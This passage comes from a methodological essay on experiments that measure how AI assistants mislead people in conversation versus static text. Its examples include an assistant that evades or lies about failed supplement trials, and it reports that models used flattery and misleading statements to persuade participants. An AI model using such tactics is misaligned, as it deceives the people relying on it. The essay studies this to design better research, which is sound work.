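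The measure may still be useful for training. Abdulhai and colleagues trained a small Llama model to keep belief misalignment low over a whole conversation, and it scored 0.11 in the house task, compared with 0.49 for the standard version. But the training rewarded the model for its effect on a simulated listener. If that listener makes mistakes like those in the charity example, the model may learn to score well with the simulation without becoming more honest with people.

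### Explanations that people can question

When an assistant explains its advice, people can question its reasoning, but the explanation can also make wrong advice more convincing. Rani and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations sometimes made people defer more to an AI because its answers seemed more authoritative.

The study's own participants followed the AI's explanations closely. They changed their first judgement in 81% of conversations where it was wrong and kept it in 99% where it was right. These figures are not evidence of good judgement, because the AI was right about every item and someone who accepted everything it said would have done even better.

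Jones's third experiment did include wrong advice, but its one-line hints gave no reasons, so it can't show whether being able to question an explanation helps. To find out, researchers could give everyone the same wrong explanation and let only half ask about it. If those who could ask relied less on the wrong advice, asking questions would have protected them. If they relied on it more, the assistant's replies would have misled them more than their questions helped.

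### One question, three replies

In the supplement example, suppose the assistant has mentioned the two favourable trials and the person asks, "How many trials have there been altogether?" This is a good question because it calls for a number, so a reply without one should be easier to recognise as an evasion.

As before, the assistant can tell the truth, which is that there have been six trials and together they show no benefit. It can also evade the question by repeating what it said about the two favourable trials, or lie by claiming there have been only two.

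Suppose that after the first answer, the person gave a rating of 70 out of 100 to the claim that the trials show a benefit. The ratings below are invented.

| Reply | False claims in the reply | Rating afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 15 | −55 |
| Evasive, and the person doesn't notice | 0 | 75 | +5 |
| Evasive, and the person notices | 0 | 50 | −20 |
| False, and the person believes it | 1 | 85 | +15 |

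The lie does the most damage here because it removes the doubt that prompted the question. The person who notices the evasion becomes less sure but still doesn't know about the four failed trials, so their rating stays well above the rating after an honest reply. Counting false claims would make the honest and evasive replies look equally harmless, although their ratings differ by 60 points when the person doesn't notice the evasion.

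## Keeping control when every participant has a different conversation

In a live conversation, researchers can't decide in advance whether a participant will ask about the number of trials, or whether the assistant will answer honestly, evade the question or lie. Two people in the same group may therefore learn very different things about the supplement. Some researchers avoid this by using a static design, while others accept it because people who use assistants at home have different conversations too.

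### A text everyone can check, or an assistant people can use

The main argument for a static design is that everyone in a group reads the same words. Researchers can check every sentence before the experiment starts and make two versions that differ in a single detail. If the two groups then differ by more than chance would explain, that detail is the cause. Another team can later repeat the experiment with the same text.

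But if 1,000 people read the same answer about the supplement, the researchers learn a lot about that answer and little about others the assistant might have given. In an interactive design, each person has a different conversation, so the result depends less on wording the researchers happened to choose.

A more serious objection is that the text researchers get from a model may not resemble what users get. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) studied this with 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement. GPT-4o and a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, first answered each question 50 times on their own. People then tried the questions with a model's help, deciding for themselves what to type.

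On their own, the two models differed in accuracy by 25 percentage points on average. The difference shrank to 9 points among people who went straight to the chatbot, and to 5 among people who first tried the question alone. A model's accuracy on a question also didn't predict well how its users did on that question. The correlation was about 0.45, but it would have been around 0.9 if model accuracy and user accuracy had measured the same thing. Users worded the questions more ambiguously than the originals, but they also caught some of the models' mistakes.

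Bean and colleagues at Oxford found a similar problem with medical advice, where the models did well on their own but the people using them did not.

ChatBench had no group that read a fixed answer, so it can't show whether reading and conversation have different effects. It does show that researchers shouldn't generate the fixed answer by giving a model a perfectly worded question. They could instead use an answer that a real user received.

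### When the assistant departs from its instructions

In an interactive design, researchers write the assistant's instructions but not its replies. Jones and colleagues found that in 3.5% of conversations, the model never argued for its assigned answer. The rate was 5.4% when the assigned answer was false and 1.5% when it was true. In most of these cases, the model failed to make its case rather than conceding.

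Participants in such conversations didn't get the intended treatment, but excluding them would bias the comparison between formats. When the model disagreed with participants and did not concede, it persuaded 71% of them, compared with 8% when it conceded. A good objection can prompt a concession, so excluding these conversations would remove some of the most capable people from the interactive group but leave similar people in the static group. It would also remove from the results the protection that follow-up questions are supposed to provide.

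The usual solution is intention-to-treat analysis, which means analysing everyone in the group they were assigned to. This keeps the groups comparable, but the result then depends on both the effect of a misleading answer and how often the assistant failed to give one.

Some researchers correct for this by dividing the effect by the share of people who received the treatment. Suppose the misleading claim raises belief by 20 points when the assistant makes it, which happens in 90% of conversations. If belief doesn't change in the other 10%, the average effect is 18 points, and 18 ÷ 0.9 gives the correct figure of 20. But an assistant that refuses to mislead may argue for the truth instead, as GPT-4o sometimes did when it was supposed to promote conspiracy theories. If belief falls by 14 points in those conversations, the average effect is 16.6 points, and the correction gives 18.4, which is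 too low.

A better solution is to write the first answer in advance. The chat program shows it to everyone, and the live model takes over from the second reply. Every participant then sees the misleading claim, and any later retraction is a result of the conversation. False acceptance is also easier to interpret, because its denominator includes only people who saw the assistant make the claim. In a free conversation, whether the assistant makes the claim can depend on what the participant types.

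### Participants who choose how much to talk

Participants in an interactive design also decide how much of the treatment they receive. In Jones's experiments, they could stop after receiving two messages, and the average conversation in the first experiment lasted 1.2 minutes of the five allowed.

Researchers can set a minimum or maximum conversation length. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) required at least three exchanges, and *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) required between two and ten turns in one part of its research. These limits make participants' conversations more alike, but three turns might still contain two factual claims or thirty. Participants who would rather stop may also type anything to reach the minimum.

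Comparing people who asked many questions with people who asked few can mislead, as the invented experiment below shows. Two groups of 200 people talk with an assistant, which gives one group an accurate first answer and the other a misleading one. Half of each group is sceptical and half is trusting. The misleading answer raises the share who believe the false claim by 20 percentage points among both sceptical and trusting people, and asking questions doesn't change what anyone believes.

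The misleading answer does change who asks many questions. After the accurate answer, 20 of the 100 sceptical people and 20 of the 100 trusting people ask many questions. After the misleading answer, 80 of the sceptical people do, because something about it bothers them, while the number of trusting people who do stays at 20.

| Share who believe the false claim (invented) | Accurate answer | Misleading answer | Apparent harm |
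|---|---|---|---|
| All sceptical people | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| All trusting people | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| People who asked many questions | 30% (20 sceptical, 20 trusting) | 38% (80 sceptical, 20 trusting) | 8 points |
| People who asked few questions | 30% (80 sceptical, 80 trusting) | 62% (20 sceptical, 80 trusting) | 32 points |

Asking many questions has no effect on the harm, but in the last two rows it appears to cut the harm from 32 points to 8. This is because the misleading answer led sceptical people to ask many questions, which left mostly trusting people in the other group.

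Researchers could remove this bias by comparing sceptical people only with other sceptical people. In a real experiment, though, they would also have to measure knowledge, patience and everything else that affects both questions and beliefs. The bias can also make questions look harmful, because someone who already wants to buy the supplement may ask a lot about doses.

For example, students who participated more in tutoring dialogues learned more in several studies reviewed in *When Are Tutorial Dialogues More Effective Than Reading?* (VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues, 2007). Motivation could explain both the participation and the learning. When Chi and colleagues trained tutors to draw students out, the students did most of the talking but learned no more than students whose tutors taught as usual.

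Rules for excluding careless participants can cause the same bias. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability* excluded conversations in which the participant's messages averaged fewer than 10 characters or their replies averaged less than five seconds. This removes people typing nonsense, but it may also remove someone who is already convinced and types "ok". People who read a static text send no messages, so the rule can't remove similar people from their group.

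Linegar and colleagues found stronger effects when they included only people who had engaged with their material on election rumours. Inattentive people may have diluted the effect, but people who engage may also differ in other ways. It's safer to base exclusions on attention checks and ratings that people complete before random assignment.

### Who leaves before the final rating

A conversation takes more effort than reading a message, so more people may quit. In the second experiment of Costello and colleagues' *Just the Facts*, the dropout rate was six times as high for the dialogue as for the single message.

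| Group | Began | Left before the final rating | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue about the conspiracy theory | 354 | 18 | 5.1% |
| Single tailored message | 367 | 3 | 0.8% |
| Dialogue on an unrelated topic | 208 | 5 | 2.4% |

If unconvinced people were the most likely to leave, this would make the dialogue look more effective than it was. Dropout in the first experiment was 2.9% and didn't differ clearly between the versions of the dialogue, so the problem mainly affects comparisons between formats.

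To check how much this mattered, the researchers repeated the analysis with everyone who had left included, assuming that their beliefs hadn't changed. The dialogue then lowered belief by 12.5 points relative to the control group, and the single message by 10.3. Both effects remained large, but the gap between them fell from 2.8 points to 2.2. About a fifth of the dialogue's estimated advantage over the message therefore depends on whether the beliefs of the few people who left changed.

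An argument with an AI can leave someone more convinced of their theory, so assuming no change isn't the worst case either. If the 18 people who left the dialogue had each become 10 points more convinced, the gap would be about 1.7 points.

In one of VanLehn's experiments, 5 of 25 students left typed tutoring and 3 of 17 left spoken tutoring, but all 20 students who read a text finished. The students who left had the same average score on the first test as those who stayed, so they didn't know less physics, but they may have been less patient or less motivated. Typed tutoring took more than seven hours on average, including time waiting for the tutor to type, while reading took less than an hour and a half.

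Researchers can prevent some dropout. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* told participants in advance whether their partner was a human or a bot, because people who discovered a bot halfway through might have lost interest.

Live partners can also disrupt random assignment before a conversation starts. In Jones's fourth experiment, participants who waited three minutes without finding a human advisor talked with the AI instead. They made up 66 of the 141 people in the AI group. This could bias the comparison, since people who join at quiet times may differ from others. The AI's advantage over human advisors remained when the researchers excluded the reassigned participants.

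### When the model is no longer available

Jones and colleagues used GPT-4.5 in their first three experiments. By the fourth, OpenAI had withdrawn it, so they switched to GPT-5.

On the same questions, GPT-5 flattered participants in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5. When defending a false answer, it made misleading statements in 84% of conversations, compared with 66% for GPT-4.5. Flattery and misleading statements were the two tactics most consistently associated with successful persuasion, so GPT-5's less frequent flattery could have made it less persuasive, while its more frequent misleading statements could have made it more persuasive.

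For the fourth experiment, the researchers also recruited paid online participants instead of students and removed six questions on which models had often conceded, so it's impossible to tell how much of any difference between the third and fourth experiments was due to the model. Comparisons within an experiment don't have this problem if all groups take part during the same period. For the same reason, researchers shouldn't compare a new interactive group with a static group from an earlier year.

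Researchers can keep static texts and conversation transcripts after the model used to produce them is no longer available. If they use a model with public weights, they can also store the model and run it again. They can also test several models at once, since a result that holds for all of them is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one.

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) compared conversation with a fixed text among 200 people who were giving advice on other people's dilemmas. Some discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while others read a text that combined considerations from all three and couldn't ask questions. Compared with reading the text, talking to each model shifted participants' priorities towards personal interests by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the study's scale. The shift had almost disappeared by the next task. The similar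 results across models suggest that the effect doesn't depend on one company's model. But no participant's conversation had the same content as the fixed text, so the experiment can't show whether taking part in a conversation, rather than the difference in content, caused the shift.

### Designs between a fixed text and a free conversation

Several designs fall between a fixed text and an unrestricted chat. They keep some features of a conversation constant and vary others.

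| Comparison | What stays the same | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted chatbot and a page with the same script | The assistant's words | Receiving the material in turns and having to respond |
| One tailored message and one generic message | A single message with no reply | Tailoring |
| Live conversation and yoked transcript | Every word of the exchange | Taking part |
| Identical first answer, with follow-up questions allowed or blocked at random | The first answer | The chance to ask |
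| Chat about the topic and chat about something else | The chat window and the presence of an AI | The material about the topic |

A scripted chatbot offers the most control. The witness-interview study used one and found no clear difference between it and a survey with the same questions. But a scripted chatbot can't give a useful answer to an unexpected question, so this design removes much of what might protect people from false beliefs.

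Including a single tailored message as a condition helps separate the effects of tailoring from those of conversation. Argyle's experiment compared such a message with both a generic one and a chat. *Just the Facts* did not include a generic message.

#### Reading someone else's conversation

Craig and colleagues used a version of the yoked transcript to study how students learn about computers. They recorded each student who worked with a computer tutor and showed the video to one other student. According to VanLehn and colleagues, two experiments published in 2004 found that students learned more by working with the tutor than by watching the video, but two published in 2006 found no difference.

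Someone who reads a yoked transcript sees answers to another person's doubts. If the reader ends up less convinced than the person who had the conversation, the reason could be that the reader didn't take part or that the arguments didn't fit their concerns. Researchers can reduce this problem by pairing people who gave similar first ratings and similar reasons. They should also use transcripts from people who quit, so that readers don't see only the conversations someone was willing to finish.

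#### Allowing or blocking the follow-up question

The fourth design addresses the bias in the invented table. Everyone reads the same first answer, and then a computer decides at random who can reply. The two groups contain similar mixtures of sceptical and trusting people, so any difference between them beyond random variation comes from being able to reply.

The result also gives an estimate for people who use that chance:

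effect of asking, among those who ask = effect of being allowed to ask ÷ share who ask

Suppose false acceptance is 40% when follow-up questions are blocked and 34% when they are allowed, and 30% of people who can ask a question do so. If being able to ask has no effect on people who don't, then asking lowers false acceptance among those who do by 6 ÷ 0.3 = 20 percentage points. This is an average over every kind of question people asked, including questions about the dose.

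*Just the Facts* came close to this design, but the AI wrote a new text for each person, so the first answers weren't identical. Rahman, Sadek and Desai also cite an earlier experiment with an AI writing assistant that favoured one side of a debate. The live assistant changed people's attitudes more than a static text with the same suggestions did.

#### A control group that also chats

Talking with an AI for several minutes may tire people or change how much they trust it, whatever the topic. A control group that talks with an AI about something else has much the same experience but doesn't see the arguments being tested. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the control group discussed a neutral, non-political topic with an AI. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting so participants couldn't bring in text from another AI.

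A comparison of formats needs a control group in each format that receives neutral material. Linegar and colleagues had one group read an article on a topic other than election rumours and another group discuss such a topic with a chatbot. This let them compare the rumour material in each format with neutral material in the same format.

### Matched content in physics lessons

VanLehn's tutoring research shows how much work it takes to make a text comparable to a conversation. In seven experiments, students answered questions such as whether a car or a truck experiences the greater force in a head-on collision (the forces are equal). In most of the experiments, every student wrote an answer, received help, and then saw a model answer. Some got help from a human or computer tutor, while others read short lessons and revised their answers.

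The researchers wrote the lessons by turning a computer tutor's dialogues into prose. Where the tutor asked which way gravity pulls on a pumpkin, the lesson stated that gravity pulls it downward. The tutor discussed only the mistakes it found in a student's answer, but the lessons covered every likely mistake.

To check how closely the materials matched, the researchers used latent semantic analysis, a statistical method that compares the vocabulary of two texts and usually gives a score between 0 and 1. The lessons scored 0.85 against the dialogues they were based on. Human tutors' words scored about 0.68 against the other materials, roughly the same as the two computer tutors scored against each other.

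This check would not be enough for misleading answers, because the method ignores word order. "The supplement beat the placebo" and "The placebo beat the supplement" would count as identical. Researchers who study false beliefs have to compare the texts claim by claim.

| Students | Text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Had studied college physics | Lessons written for their level | No reliable difference between tutoring and reading |
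| Had not studied college physics | Lessons written for their level | Almost no reliable differences |
| Had not studied college physics | Lessons written for more advanced students | Tutoring was better in one experiment, and for the weakest students in another |
| Had studied college physics | Textbook passages, with no questions to answer | Tutoring was better, and the textbook was no better than no teaching |

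Tutored students learned more than students who read the textbook, but the textbook covered the material differently and its readers didn't have to answer any questions. When other students read the matched lessons and wrote answers, the advantage of tutoring disappeared, although reading took about an hour and tutoring took two to three. A researcher who had run only the textbook experiment might have concluded that conversation teaches better than reading.

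But tutoring helped a great deal when the text was too difficult. In the experiment with the high dropout, students who talked aloud with a tutor did better than readers by 1.64 standard deviations, and those who typed did better by 0.80. A tutor can explain a word or step the student doesn't understand, much like the speaker in Schober and Clark's experiment with unfamiliar figures.

These findings partly support the view that content matters more than format, but the groups were small. The first experiment had 18 to 24 students per group, enough to reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more. The tutors were also trying to teach the truth. Someone misled about the supplement may understand the answer perfectly and just not know about the four failed trials, so being able to ask for clarification might not help them.

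### How many people a comparison of formats needs

Even a well-controlled experiment can be too small to compare formats. Suppose each group has *n* people and the outcome has a standard deviation of σ. A group's average has a variance of σ²/*n*, and variances add up when we subtract one independent average from another. A simple comparison of a misleading answer with an accurate one involves two groups:

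variance of the simple difference = 2σ²/*n*

The contrast between formats subtracts one such difference from another, so it involves four groups:

variance of the contrast = 4σ²/*n*

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 0.05 level, the true effect has to be about 2.8 times its standard error, which is the square root of the variance. Solving for *n* gives the number of people needed in each group. If *D* is the simple difference and *C* is the contrast:

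simple difference: *n* = 2 × 2.8² × σ² ÷ *D*²

contrast: *n* = 4 × 2.8² × σ² ÷ *C*²

A contrast is often smaller than the effects it compares. If a misleading answer adds 20 percentage points of false belief in one format and 10 in the other, the contrast is 10 points, half of the larger effect. Putting *C* = *D*/2 into the second formula gives:

*n* = 16 × 2.8² × σ² ÷ *D*²

This is eight times the number per group needed for the simple difference, because the extra groups double the number and halving the effect multiplies it by four. The experiment also has four groups instead of two, so it needs 16 times as many people in total.

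For shares near 50%, σ is about 0.5. Detecting a simple difference of 20 percentage points then takes 98 people per group, or 196 in total. Detecting a contrast of 10 points takes 784 per group, or 3,136 in total. Very few experiments comparing formats have been this large.

When the outcome is a slider rating, adjusting for each person's first rating can reduce these sample sizes. If first and final ratings have a correlation of 0.6, the adjustment removes 36% of the variance, so the experiment needs 36% fewer people. The simple comparison also needs 36% fewer, so the contrast still needs eight times as many people per group.

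### A design for the supplement example

The following experiment would separate the effect of extra information from the effect of taking part:

1. Participants read a neutral description of an invented supplement and rate the statement "Trials show that this supplement improves sleep" from 0 to 100. Researchers carry out all exclusions at this stage.
2. A computer randomly assigns each person to an accurate or a misleading first answer. Researchers have written both answers in advance, and everyone sees theirs in the same chat window.
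3. The computer also assigns each person to one of three formats. Readers can't reply. Live participants can send up to five messages but don't have to send any. Yoked readers see the same first answer, followed by the rest of a live participant's conversation, one turn at a time.
4. Everyone rates the statement again and also rates a true one about the trials, so that the researchers can calculate discernment. They repeat both ratings a week later, and the researchers then explain what the misleading answer left out.

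Because the supplement is invented, participants can't look up the trials or buy the product during that week. The drawback is that they also can't catch a lie by checking it elsewhere, so the experiment measures only the protection the conversation itself provides.

Researchers should tell the misleading assistant only that it must not volunteer the four failed trials, and then record whether it corrects the false impression, evades or lies when someone asks about other trials. If they told it to confess or to lie, their instructions would determine whether asking questions protects or harms participants. Half of the live conversations could use one model and half another, with all groups taking part during the same weeks.

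Researchers can calculate the harm within each format as in the four-cell experiment. The difference between live conversation and reading then has two parts:

live − reader = (yoked − reader) + (live − yoked)

The first part is the effect of the extra material in the conversation, and the second is the effect of taking part, including having one's own questions answered. Suppose the harm is 20 percentage points for readers, 12 for yoked readers and 18 for live participants. Live conversation then reduces the harm by only 2 points, because the extra material reduces it by 8 and taking part adds 6. Without the yoked group, researchers would probably conclude that format hardly matters.

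The main analysis should count every participant in the group the computer assigned them to. It should treat people who leave as if their first rating hadn't changed, and then test less favourable assumptions. It shouldn't divide people by how many questions they asked.

If the shares matched those in the invented four-cell experiment, the researchers would need about 615 people in each of the six groups to detect a contrast of 10 points. Allowing for 5% dropout, they would need to recruit about 3,900 people. Even then, they would have only about a 60% chance of detecting the 8-point effect in this example and about a 40% chance of detecting the 6-point effect. To detect the 6-point effect reliably, they would need nearly three times as many people.
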